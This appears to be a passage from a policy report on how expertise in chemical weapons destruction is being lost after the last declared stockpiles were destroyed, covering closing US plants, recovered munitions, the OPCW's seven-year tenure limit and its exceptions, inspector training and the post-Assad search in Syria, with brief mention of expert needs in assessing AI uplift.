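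These schemes helped people find work but were not designed to keep knowledge of chemical weapons in use. In WTVQ's *Blue Grass chemical weapons plant outlines closure and cleanup plans*, Mark York, the communications manager at Blue Grass, recommended his colleagues to employers as people who "know how to work in high-hazardous conditions", a skill that many industries would pay for. The job fair organisers also tried to keep workers in the area, where the contractors had hired about half of them.

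The new employers on the two sites will mostly work with explosives. Voyager Technologies is building a plant on the former Pueblo depot to make propulsion systems and black powder, and expects to create about 120 jobs, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Construction begins on new space and defense technology facility at PuebloPlex* (2026). Blue Grass Army Depot plans to reuse part of the destruction site for a factory making explosives and propellants, according to DVIDS's *The Blue Grass Army Depot Welcomes New Commander During Change of Command* (2026). An ordnance technician could use much of their earlier training in such a factory, but an air-monitoring chemist would have little reason to maintain their knowledge of nerve agents.

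Some Army staff stayed in the field. Colonel Rodney McCutcheon, for example, commanded Blue Grass Chemical Activity, then became the last commander of Pueblo Chemical Depot, and took charge of a new chemical unit in Alabama the day after the ceremony that closed the depot. Wheaton writes that the end of surety status freed surety experts to support the Army in other ways, but does not say how many did so.

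Other laid-off contractors may have found it harder to get Army jobs because of a hiring freeze in 2025. According to GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the freeze led the Defense Department to hire about 59,500 fewer civilians that year than in recent years. The department also approved about 53,200 applications from civilian staff for deferred resignation. These figures cover the whole department, so they do not show whether any chemical weapons specialists left.

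### Keeping skills and records

PEO ACWA's clearest attempt to retain technical expertise was the field office it set up at the Anniston depot in Alabama in 2014, after the destruction plant there shut. The staff designed and tested improvements to the machinery for the Pueblo and Blue Grass plants. They also destroyed more than a million agent-free explosive parts that the two plants had removed from munitions.

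This preserved skills because the engineers had new problems to solve at the next two plants. No further plants are planned. The Anniston team destroyed its last parts in April 2025 and demolished its detonation chamber in May. PEO ACWA expects to need the staff only into 2027, and the programme will end when Pueblo and Blue Grass have closed.

The Army has kept some of the equipment and written down some of the knowledge. In 2025 it took apart three detonation chambers at Pueblo so that Army organisations in Alabama and Maryland could reuse them. CMA's specialists in recovered munitions finished a reference guide to American chemical weapons the same year, according to the Department of War. A guide like that preserves what MacKenzie and Spinardi call explicit knowledge. A newcomer could use it to look up what was inside a given shell in 1955, but would need practice to read an X-ray of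 the same shell after seventy years in wet ground.

### Recovered and buried munitions

That practice is still available, because the United States buried many chemical munitions before the treaty and is still digging them up. CMA's Recovered Chemical Materiel Directorate assesses and destroys them. Its director described the usual sequence in a briefing (Rock 2025). When someone finds a munition containing an unknown liquid, the directorate sends a mobile assessment team. An Army unit packs the item in a sealed container. Specialists X-ray it to see whether it holds liquid and how the explosives are arranged, and use a neutron instrument to identify the chemical elements inside without opening it. A panel of experts, the Materiel Assessment Review Board, then decides what the filling is and recommends what to do with it. A crew then destroys the item, often in a transportable sealed vessel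 that holds up to six at a time.

The directorate handles far fewer munitions than the plants did, but each one takes more judgement, because a recovery team starts with a corroded object and has to work out what it is, whereas workers at Pueblo knew from the records that the next shell would contain mustard agent. Recovery work may be better training than a production line for someone who wants to learn how chemical munitions are built and how they age. Rock's list of missions completed as of July 2024 covers 15 sites from Hawaii to New Jersey.

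The largest job is still ahead, at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where the Army buried hundreds of thousands of chemical and conventional weapons after the Second World War. Lobos (2025), in *New Army activity leverages chemical expertise for future success*, expects the clean-up to last for decades. In January 2025, CMA set up the Redstone Chemical Activity to store the recovered items, monitor the air and account for each item under the treaty. McCutcheon moved from Pueblo to lead this unit. He told Lobos that his staff could reuse lessons from the stockpile sites, but that the work was "a different deal" because others had already counted and properly stored the munitions at those sites before he arrived.

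Neither Rock nor Lobos says how many people do this work. A single figure would be hard to define because the Army Corps of Engineers manages the digging at Redstone, a separate unit packs and transports the munitions, and the directorate runs the assessment and destruction. Rock listed only one need for the programme, "predictable and consistent funding". Projects start when somebody finds a burial site and money is available to clear it, so a team could easily lose people between projects.

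### How much expertise went with the jobs

The plants were temporary from the start. "It was never designed to be a continuing operation," York said of Blue Grass in 2025. The National Academies' *Initial Closure Planning for the Blue Grass and Pueblo Chemical Agent Destruction* (2020) gave advice on closing both sites three years before the last rocket was destroyed. The end of these jobs therefore shows that the programme did what Congress asked. Whether the country also lost something it needs depends on how many of the workers had knowledge that is hard to replace.

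Most of them probably did not. The contractors recruited about half of the Blue Grass workforce locally, in a region that had stored chemical weapons but had never had a plant to destroy them. These people learned the work in the years around the start of operations in 2019. If the United States needed another plant, it could presumably train another crew the same way, as long as enough experienced people were left to teach it.

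Some expertise had also left the programme well before 2023. The U.S. Army's *Final chapter of chemical weapons destruction begins* reports that the Army engineers in Huntsville who built many of the earlier plants regarded their part in the programme as largely over by 2014. Destruction was then paused nationally, from January 2012, when CMA finished at its last site, until March 2015, when Pueblo began destroying weapons. The work resumed successfully after those three years, which counts against the idea that these skills disappear as soon as the work stops. But during the pause PEO ACWA was still building Blue Grass and preparing the new Pueblo plant to operate, so experienced people had related work to move to, which they no longer have.

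Companies can also retain expertise for a while. Bechtel (2023) says it has destroyed chemical weapons at four of the nine original American sites and has worked in the field since the 1980s. Its managers could apply what they learned at one plant to the next. With no next plant, the company has less reason to keep them together, and it will increasingly depend on its files and on former employees who can be reached and are willing to help.

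The serious loss is therefore likely to be among a small group: the engineers who worked out what to do with shells that the machines could not open, the senior analysts who decided whether an alarm was real, and the managers who knew the reasons behind the procedures. Nobody has published a count of them. The layoff notices group people by employer and sometimes by job title, which does not show who could look at an unfamiliar munition and identify what was wrong with it. The two plants had nearly 3,000 jobs in 2023, and these specialists could have held a few dozen or several hundred of them.

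Even those specialists could seldom judge an AI system's advice on making a chemical weapons agent, though they could judge its advice on handling, detecting or destroying one.

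## How the OPCW's seven-year limit turns over its experts

A staff rule limits most of the OPCW's experts to seven years of service in total, so the OPCW has to replace them even when it still has work for them. The American plants, by contrast, laid people off because the work ran out. If the OPCW had hired at a steady rate and made no exceptions, about half of the experts it employed in July 2023 would have left by December 2026, and the rest would leave by July 2030. The treaty's members have created three exceptions since 2014, each with a cap.

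### Whom the limit covers

The Conference of the States Parties set the limit in a staff regulation it adopted in July 1999, two years after the treaty took effect. The limit applies to nearly all Professional staff, the category that includes inspectors, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). It does not apply to General Service staff, who do support work, or to language staff, such as translators.

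The Director-General may also stay longer than seven years, since members can renew the four-year term once. Fernando Arias served his second term from July 2022 to July 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). A chemist who joined on Arias's first day in 2018 would have had to leave a year before him.

In every decision on the subject, members call the OPCW a "non-career organisation", but they do not explain why they want one. They do cite the Convention's rule on hiring, which makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration and also asks for staff from as many parts of the world as possible. A time limit helps widen the geographical mix because it regularly opens posts to people from other member states.

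Another plausible reason for the limit is independence, though the limit can also undermine it. Rotation stops a permanent group in The Hague from controlling how the OPCW interprets the treaty. However, an inspector who must find another job within seven years, perhaps with their own government, has a reason not to annoy that government. But in the 2023 negotiations, the delegations that resisted loosening the limit based their argument on geography.

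### Rehiring inspectors

Members made the first exception in December 2014, when the Conference allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) required former inspectors to stay away for one full year before returning, limited their return to three years, and excluded anyone past the retirement age. Rehired people could make up no more than 20 per cent of the inspectors at any time. The Conference described this as an exceptional measure that set no precedent for most other staff.

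The Conference has renewed the measure four times. For the first renewal, in November 2017, the Executive Council recommended terms that still required a break in service but no longer fixed its length. The terms also ruled out a second return and required the Director-General to check whether he could promote somebody before rehiring anyone. In the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017), the Council called rehiring "a critical requirement to ensure continuity" and noted that similar organisations may keep some staff for longer. In 2019 the Conference renewed the measure again and gave rehired inspectors more teaching to do.

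Members had planned the next review for 2021 but did not renew the measure until November 2022. That year, the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) projected a deficit of experienced inspectors for 2023 and 2024, because 21 team leaders were due to reach their limit in 2023 and too few new inspectors had enough experience to be promoted. The pandemic had cut the number of inspections in 2020, 2021 and 2022, so new inspectors had gained less experience. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular tenure, including those 21 team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024).

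An inspector's seven years keep counting even when there is little inspection work, as happened during the pandemic. An inspector who joined in January 2020 spent three of their seven years in a period with few inspections. They will reach the limit in January 2027 after perhaps four normal years. Another interruption has now begun. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November 2026 that they owed about 20 million euros, roughly a quarter of the year's budget. She had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

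The Conference also changed the cap at the 2024 renewal, from 20 per cent of the inspectors in post to 20 per cent of the authorised inspector posts. If the OPCW had 100 authorised posts and 20 were vacant, the old rule would allow 16 rehired inspectors and the new one would allow 20. The change makes no difference when every post is full, and helps most when the OPCW is short of inspectors.

### Extensions, and a way back for other staff

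The limit also covers experts who are not inspectors. Members discussed a wider change between 2020 and 2022 and again in 2023, when the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama chaired five meetings on it. The two ambassadors reported that the vast majority of delegations supported changes as long as they were modest and clear. Delegations nearly agreed to let some people stay past seven years. They could not agree on letting former staff return, because some feared that this would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Those delegations also noted that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors.

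On 30 November 2023 the Conference therefore adopted only the extensions. The Director-General may extend a contract by one year at a time, for up to three years beyond the normal seven, and for no more than 10 posts at once (OPCW, 2023). Extensions are allowed only in exceptional circumstances, when a particular function or project needs continuity. The staff member must also have an excellent record, including in passing on knowledge. That condition gives experts a reason to share what they know, when they might otherwise keep it to themselves in the hope of staying on as irreplaceable.

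The proposal on rehiring came back a year later, when New Zealand and Mexico circulated a paper on it to the Conference. The Conference left the decision to the Executive Council, which adopted the measure in March 2025. The Director-General may now designate posts for which former staff can apply alongside everyone else. They should normally have been away for at least three years, although the Director-General can waive this. A successful applicant gets a second seven-year tenure, which cannot be extended, and nobody can return under the measure more than once. Staff rehired this way may hold at most 20 posts at a time (OPCW, 2025).

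| Exception | Adopted | Cap | Extra service | Gap before it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehiring of inspectors | December 2014; renewed 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 | 20% of authorised inspector posts | up to 3 years | a break of unspecified length | 2026 |
| Extensions | November 2023 | 10 posts | up to 3 years, one at a time | none | after three years |
| Rehiring into designated posts | March 2025 | 20 posts | 7 years | normally 3 years | 2027 |

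Only the extensions let an expert keep working without a gap. Both kinds of rehiring require the person to leave first. This protects the principle that nobody makes a career at the OPCW, but it interrupts the continuity that members say they want. During the gap, which can last months or years, the successor has to work without the predecessor's help, and the predecessor may take a permanent job elsewhere.

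Two of the three measures came up for review at the end of 2026. The Conference had promised to review the rehiring of inspectors at that year's session, which TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026) dates to 23–27 November. The three-year trial of the extensions ended on 30 November, three days after the session closed. The Council is supposed to evaluate the extensions after the trial and then advise the Conference, so members could leave the decision on extensions until 2027 and still follow their own timetable.

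Early accounts of the November session do not mention tenure, so it is unclear whether members renewed either measure. The British delegation asked members to make sure, before the treaty's next review conference in 2028, that the Secretariat's expertise remains fit for purpose. Its speech, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, proposed no change to the seven-year limit.

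### How fast the limit replaces people

The Director-General reports to the Council every year on how the tenure policy has worked. In July 2025 the Council considered the report covering 2024. The Council's and member states' decisions on tenure give only one figure for departures, 35 inspectors in 2023, and none for people rehired or given extensions. A simple calculation can still show how fast staff turn over under the limit and how much the exceptions could slow that turnover.

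Suppose that the OPCW spreads its hiring evenly, that everyone stays for exactly seven years, and that nobody gets an exception. One seventh of the covered staff, or 14.3 per cent, then leaves each year. By December 2026, three years and five months after July 2023, 49 per cent of the July 2023 staff have left. The last of them leave in July 2030. Early resignations would make the turnover faster, so one seventh a year is a minimum if hiring is even and nobody gets an exception.

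Hiring has not been even. If most of the 35 inspectors left in the first half of 2023, their replacements had only recently started in July, and fewer than half of the inspectors in post that month will have reached their limit by now. If most left in the second half, more than half will have. A wave of departures also tends to recur seven years later, when the replacements reach their limit together. Those who joined in 2023 will do so in 2030, unless many resign earlier.

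The effect of the exceptions depends on how many posts people hold after their first seven years. With *N* covered posts, of which *R* have such people in them, the number of newcomers per year is

(*N* − *R*) / 7

Each post in *R* therefore reduces the yearly intake by one seventh of a person. If the 10 extended and 20 designated posts were always full, the OPCW would hire about four fewer newcomers a year, however large its staff.

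Rehiring can make a bigger difference among inspectors because its cap is a percentage of their posts. If rehired inspectors held a fifth of the posts, the maximum allowed, newcomers would fill 11.4 per cent of inspector posts each year instead of 14.3. Inspectors in their first seven years have served 3.5 years on average, while rehired ones, who can serve up to three more years after their first seven, have served about 8.5. The average across all inspectors would then be 4.5 years, about a year more than without rehiring. A team with one veteran in five may gain more than that average implies if the veteran leads the team or trains the others.

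A hypothetical organisation has 300 covered posts, 100 of them for inspectors, and reaches every cap under the three measures, with nobody counted twice. People past their first seven years would then hold 50 posts, and the yearly intake would fall from about 43 to 36. Up to 50 of the 300 people employed in July 2023 could still be there in July 2030, when the simple calculation leaves none of them.

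The real number will almost certainly be smaller. To reach the maximum, the OPCW would have to fill every place with someone who was there in 2023 rather than someone who left earlier, and members would have to keep all three measures in force. The 30 general places are also open to lawyers and accountants, not just people who know chemical weapons. Even if the exceptions were used in full, people who arrived after July 2023 would hold five sixths of the posts in this example.

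Inspectors' experience of stockpile destruction depends on when they joined. Those who left in 2023 after seven years had joined in about 2016, when Russia and the United States were still destroying weapons. Anyone who joined after 2017 could have watched only the American programme, and anyone who joined after July 2023 has seen no declared stockpile. New inspectors can still learn from recovered munitions, and from Syria, where inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions in August 2026. But by the middle of 2030, the OPCW will have to rely on staff covered by exceptions to the limit, or on people who learned the work for their own governments, for experience inside a working stockpile destruction plant.

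### Passing knowledge on

The OPCW responds to this turnover mainly through knowledge management, which means recording what staff know and having them teach it to others. Its *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) commits the Secretariat to an organisation-wide knowledge management strategy, partly to prevent the loss of expertise in producing, processing, detecting, analysing and destroying chemical warfare agents. Expertise in production is the hardest of these to preserve because very few people the OPCW could now recruit have ever made agent in bulk.

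The strategy relies partly on staff teaching each other. The members' 2023 decision called for training in how to hand over knowledge, handover sessions, and mentoring. Rehired inspectors have had a formal part in this since 2019, when the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* listed cross-training, handovers, contributions to technical databases and "tradecraft mentoring" among their tasks. The OPCW writes these duties into each person's work plan, according to its job advertisement *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*. Mentoring can pass on tacit knowledge that databases convey poorly, such as how to run a team at a hostile site.

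The oldest experts can't come back this way, because the advertisement requires applicants to be able to serve for three years before they reach the OPCW's mandatory retirement age and to be fully fit for inspection work. These conditions are sensible for someone who may have to wear a protective suit in the heat, but they exclude retired inspectors who can no longer go on missions and would still make excellent teachers. Nothing in the tenure rules obviously stops the OPCW from inviting them to give a course, which may be cheaper than rehiring them.

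Other training takes place at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened in May 2023, two months before the last declared stockpile was destroyed. The OPCW also uses the centre for research, chemical analysis and testing new technology. It serves chemists from member states too, especially poorer countries, which spreads expertise beyond the Secretariat. Analysts can keep up most of their skills there, but the centre is less useful for learning to verify the destruction of a stockpile, because no laboratory reproduces a plant that opens dozens of shells a day.

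The Secretariat depends on exercises to prepare for rare missions, and its medium-term plan includes a promise to make those exercises more realistic. At their first review conference in 2003, members asked it to keep "a high standard of readiness" for challenge inspections, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). For such an inspection, a team goes to a site at short notice because one member suspects another of breaking the treaty. The OPCW also wants to be able to verify a whole new stockpile if one of the four states outside the treaty joins and declares one. An inspector could easily serve seven years without doing either, so exercises may be the only practice most inspectors get.

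### Whether the measures work

There is little evidence that these measures preserve expertise. In the 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024 renewals, members judged from experience that rehiring had been important for continuity. They were in a good position to know whether rehired inspectors did useful work, but useful work does not by itself show that those inspectors also made their younger colleagues more skilled. Since 2014, members have asked the Director-General to report on whether they did.

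The history of the exceptions gives some reason to doubt that handovers work well. If they did, the OPCW should need its veterans less over time, but members have kept an "exceptional and interim measure" going since 2014 and have added two more. This is weak evidence, because the pandemic and the departure of 21 team leaders in one year would have caused a shortage even with excellent mentoring.

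Recruitment for senior posts offers another, even weaker hint. In 2026 the OPCW advertised for a director of its Verification Division, which assesses whether members comply with the treaty. It then reopened the vacancy "in order to expand the pool of candidates", according to *Director, Verification (D-2)*. Too few applicants may have had the right expertise, but the OPCW may equally have wanted more women or candidates from more countries.

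The OPCW could collect better evidence fairly easily. It could compare how long new inspectors took to qualify as team leaders with and without a rehired mentor. It could also give the same exercise to teams with and without a veteran, and see which mistakes the veteran prevented. These results would help the Council in 2027, when it has to evaluate the second-tenure measure and may also have to advise on the extensions.

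### Should the limit stay?

A good argument for the limit is that it helps the OPCW adapt its staff as its work changes. While stockpiles existed, the OPCW needed many people who could count and sample munitions. It now needs relatively more who understand industrial chemistry, and its medium-term plan also calls for specialists in AI, data science and biochemistry. Because it replaces at least a seventh of its experts every year, it can change its mix of skills without dismissing anyone. If it had given its first inspectors permanent contracts in 1997, some of them would still hold posts designed for the stockpiles.

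The limit also spreads knowledge. Every year, people who have seen how the OPCW inspects leave The Hague, and many countries could use them in a ministry, a customs service or a laboratory. For a member state with few chemical specialists, one returning inspector may matter more than a slightly more experienced team at headquarters. This benefit depends on former staff finding such jobs.

The argument against the limit became stronger in July 2023, when the destruction of declared stockpiles ended. While the destruction plants were running, the OPCW could replace an inspector who left with a newcomer who would learn the same things at the same kind of plant. Now, when someone who has watched the destruction of a stockpile leaves, the successor has no comparable place to learn, and the OPCW cannot recover that experience by hiring and training. It can still replace industrial inspectors, because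 newcomers have plenty of chemical plants to learn in.

A single limit for nearly all professionals therefore fits badly with what members say they want to preserve. The inspector measure aims at the right group, but it allows only three years and makes rehiring a last resort. The other 30 places are not reserved for weapons expertise. Members could keep rotation for most staff and exempt a small number of named skills, as they already do for languages. Translators are exempt because they are hard to replace, and the same reasoning applies to the last people who know how to verify the destruction of a stockpile.

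Such a compromise seems workable, judging by other international bodies. In the 2023 talks, delegations and the Secretariat cited the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear test ban treaty organisation as non-career bodies like the OPCW. Later that year, the Conference accepted that comparable organisations apply their tenure rules more flexibly and are still non-career bodies. The worry about geography remains, because the countries that once had stockpiles also have most of the people who know about them. But with 10 or 20 exempt posts, other regions would lose one to three openings a year.

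An inspector's departure is a smaller loss to the world's supply of specialists than to the OPCW, because the former inspector keeps their knowledge and is free to advise a government or a company that wants to test an AI model. How long that knowledge stays useful depends on the next job. An inspector who moves to a defence laboratory will keep practising, while one who moves to a fertiliser company probably will not.

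## What OPCW inspectors are now asked to do

Since July 2023, industry inspections have made up a larger share of OPCW inspectors' work because there are no stockpile destruction plants left to monitor. The OPCW does no more industry inspections than it did before the pandemic. Inspectors still see real chemical weapons, but these are mostly old ones that have been dug up and, since May 2026, some that the former Syrian government hid.

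### Factories in place of destruction plants

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at ordinary plants that make no scheduled chemicals, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 plants. Members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in their two-year budget decision (OPCW, 2025). In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, India objects to calling this an increase, because the OPCW did 241 a year before the pandemic.

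By a rough calculation, going from 200 inspections a year to 241 replaces little of the lost work. Inspections of ordinary plants took about nine inspector days each in 2023, so 41 more would add about 370 inspector days a year. The American destruction plants took 2,572 in 2023. Plants with scheduled chemicals may take longer to inspect than ordinary ones, but not by enough to make up the difference. Most of the time that inspectors once spent at destruction plants must therefore have gone to other missions or to training, or been lost when posts were cut.

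Industry inspections exercise some relevant skills, though an inspector can do them for years without seeing a munition. A chemical engineer on the team reviews the plant's documents and calculates a mass balance, which shows whether the raw materials going in account for the products coming out. Inspectors can use much the same arithmetic to check a state's weapons declaration, by comparing the precursors it bought with the agent it says it made.

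By 10 March 2026, inspectors had completed 45 of the 210 inspections planned for the year, slightly ahead of an even pace. But Fernando Arias, then Director-General, warned members that insecurity, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing them all.

### Old and abandoned weapons

In March 2024 Arias said the OPCW was in a "so-called post-destruction phase" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2024). Two years later he told members not to call the period of destruction over until Japan and China had recovered and destroyed every chemical weapon that Japan abandoned in China.

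The Japanese army buried these chemical munitions in pits in China as it retreated at the end of the Second World War. They have decayed, but most of the explosive charges and agents are still active, according to *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Arias, 2025). By 31 January 2026, Japan had reported destroying 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items (86 per cent), and the OPCW had verified their destruction. About 25,000 items remain, and excavation continues. Inspectors went to China seven times between the Council's October 2025 and March 2026 sessions.

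This is probably the remaining work closest to monitoring a stockpile plant, because inspectors watch a continuing programme destroy large numbers of munitions. In the same months they inspected old chemical weapons in Belgium, France, Germany and the United States. They also checked two former production plants, one in Russia and one in Iraq, that had been converted to peaceful use.

### Whom the OPCW recruits

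Published figures for the number of inspectors are incomplete. In their budget decision, members said they expected the OPCW to have "an adequate number of inspectors" in 2026 and 2027 but gave no figure. Fifty-three inspectors attended a training course between October 2025 and March 2026, so at least that many were in post during that period. Eleven new inspectors finished their initial training in the year to July 2025, and 35 reached the end of their regular tenure in 2023. These figures cover different periods and groups, so they do not show whether the total has fallen.

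The specialisms are clearer. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a vacancy notice for jobs starting in August 2026, describes four.

| Specialism | Experience required | Work with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical chemist | Chemical industry, research or a forensic laboratory | Taking and analysing samples; gathering evidence of suspected attacks |
| Chemical production technologist | Chemical industry | Assessing the technology of declared weapons; monitoring their destruction |
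| Chemical weapons and munitions specialist | Toxic chemicals, chemical weapons, munitions, bomb disposal or hazardous-materials response, and investigations | Identifying munitions, assessing their condition and examining them without opening them |
| Advanced health and safety specialist | Recent hands-on emergency or remote medical care | Protecting and treating inspectors; assessing casualties |

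Applicants need at least five years' experience with an advanced degree, or seven with a first degree. Munitions specialists without a degree can qualify with 11 years' experience and suitable training, for example in the military. The notice still lists monitoring destruction plants among the duties. The OPCW may want to keep that ability, or it may just not have updated the job description.

Only the munitions specialists need a background in weapons or chemical defence. The production technologists come from ordinary industry and join non-routine missions, such as investigations, only if they volunteer. This makes sense for a body that mostly inspects factories, but it means the OPCW does not recruit them for knowledge of how to make chemical weapons, though an assessor of AI uplift would often need that knowledge.

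Training fills part of the gap. In October 2024, 11 inspectors gained or renewed a certificate in Schedule 1 chemistry, a mandatory course on how chemists synthesise these agents and how they break down. The OPCW describes the course content as theoretical. An inspector who has taken it might recognise an error in a written procedure, but would not know from practice where production tends to fail.

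Inspectors who may work near chemical warfare agents must also take toxic chemical training, which teaches them to detect the agents and handle them safely. Fifteen people took it in Slovakia in October 2024 and ten in Serbia in March 2025. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised reconnaissance and sampling with live agents in an advanced course. Only four inspectors renewed their basic qualification in examining munitions with X-rays and ultrasound in April 2025. These courses are small, but the OPCW is also small, and the 13 inspectors who took the advanced course could staff several missions.

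### Missions at short notice

The Convention provides for two kinds of emergency mission, the challenge inspection and the investigation of alleged use, in which a team examines a reported attack. No member has requested either since the Convention took effect in 1997. Governments have preferred looser arrangements, under which the OPCW has sent experts to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

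In three technical assistance visits to Ukraine, the OPCW confirmed that several battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control agent banned in warfare, but did not determine who had used it. In November 2026 Britain asked other members to let the OPCW identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Ukraine had just published its own investigation, and Britain said the Secretariat had confirmed that the investigation's methodology was sound.

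The OPCW cannot assign itself this work. In March 2026, Arias told members that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative over the alleged attacks in Sudan's civil war. How much practice its investigators get therefore depends on both how often chemical weapons are used and what governments ask the OPCW to do.

### Syria before 2025

Since 2013, Syria has been the hardest and longest test for the OPCW's specialists. In 2005 its government told a United Nations committee that it had no chemical weapons. After the Ghouta attack of 21 August 2013, it agreed to join the Convention under Russian and American pressure and the threat of air strikes (AFP, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria*, 2026). The Executive Council adopted a plan to destroy Syria's weapons on 27 September, 37 days after the attack. If another state joins the Convention, the OPCW may get as little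 warning.

Syria declared 27 production facilities from its four-decade chemical weapons programme, as well as the stockpile that foreign ships took away in 2014. OPCW inspectors soon concluded that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, and the Secretariat set up a Declaration Assessment Team to question Syrian officials about it. Over 28 rounds of talks, the team got Syria to amend its declaration 20 times. Of the 26 issues the team had raised since 2014, 19 were still open in March 2026, and some involved large quantities of chemical agent and munitions.

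Meanwhile, other teams investigated attacks. The Fact-Finding Mission determined whether anyone had used toxic chemicals, but at the Syrian government's request its mandate excluded identifying the attackers. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations took on that task in 2015. It blamed the Syrian armed forces for four attacks and Islamic State for three before disagreement in the Security Council ended its work in 2017. OPCW members then told the Secretariat to continue it. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team had published five reports by January 2026, the latest on a helicopter attack at Kafr Zeita in 2016. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state.

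### The search since Assad fell

The overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 gave inspectors access to places and people that his government had kept from them. Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW Secretariat visited 20 locations, some of them several times, and took 19 samples. A sample from one site contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents. In January 2026, the Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages.

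At 20 locations a year, inspectors would need until about March 2030 to visit 100. The last of the staff employed in July 2023 must leave a few months later under the seven-year limit, unless an exception covers them. The pace of visits may change. After each visit, somebody must still assess what is there, declare it if necessary and destroy it.

Even with good information from experts, inspectors may be unable to examine suspected chemical weapons at a site they do not control. In August 2025, chemical weapons specialists from the Assad government told the OPCW Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW thought the cylinders might count as chemical weapons and advised the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. Inspectors could not visit until the base was safe to enter, and when they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials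 said the next day that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

The search produced its biggest result in May 2026, when inspectors and Syrian officials found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026), some were aerial bombs matching those used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and others were rockets of the type used at Ghouta. The earlier investigations probably helped, since matching an intact bomb to an old attack requires a good record of the wreckage.

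In July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy part of the find at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including materials for making a nerve agent, according to AP (2026). OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November a team identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), a pan-Arab newspaper.

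Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Security Council in January that the new tasks would probably be more complex than those of 11 years earlier. In 2014 the OPCW dealt mainly with chemicals that Syria had declared and ships could carry away. It now has to look for weapons in places that may contain mines, and some weapons may be too difficult to move before they are destroyed.

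### Who does the work in Syria

Syria told other members that it had neither the resources nor the expertise to eliminate the remains of the programme alone, and the Secretariat agreed. Arias noted in 2025 that the new authorities knew very little about what they had inherited. The expertise has had to come from the OPCW, other governments and people who worked for Assad.

The OPCW created an Office of Special Missions in 2025 to organise its operations in Syria and any other non-routine missions. A core group of staff runs it and draws on colleagues from the Inspectorate, the Verification Division and elsewhere. Since October 2025 the office has kept teams from several disciplines in Damascus, replacing them regularly. The team there in March 2026 had seven staff, who were waiting until it was safe enough to travel home. Other teams may have been larger.

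Rehired staff have helped to prepare for such missions. The OPCW reported in July 2025 that rehired inspectors had noticeably improved its work, mainly by sharing what they knew, but it did not say how many had gone to Syria. Rehiring matters because anyone who had joined by the end of 2014 reached the seven-year limit by the end of 2021, so veterans of the first Syrian mission could take part in 2026 only under an exception.

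Other governments have mostly given money and training. Britain had contributed £3.5 million to the OPCW's Syria trust fund by October 2026, according to the UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. In November, Syrian officials and a German delegation discussed support and training for Syria's own specialised teams, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. If Germany trains these teams, the mission will increase the number of people who can deal with chemical munitions, and the OPCW's tenure rules won't apply to the Syrians.

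The people who built Assad's programme may be the inspectors' most valuable source, but they are certainly the most awkward. They know where the weapons went, and some know how their colleagues made them. By June 2026 the Syrian authorities had arrested 18 suspects, including technical officials. The government has good reason to want both justice and information, but the prospect of trial might persuade some specialists to cooperate and others to keep quiet.

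### Who pays

The regular budget pays for industry inspections, but the Syria mission depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Members approved 82.9 million euros for 2026, including 33.2 million for verification, and 82.0 million for 2027. The regular budget for 2024 was 85.1 million, and the draft for 2025 was 87.6 million (OPCW, 2024). The 2026 total includes a new special fund for Syria of 438,498 euros, about half of one per cent. Members agreed that voluntary contributions should cover most of the mission's costs for as long as that was sustainable. In its statement on the 2026–2027 budget, China listed the fund and the number of industry inspections among its remaining concerns.

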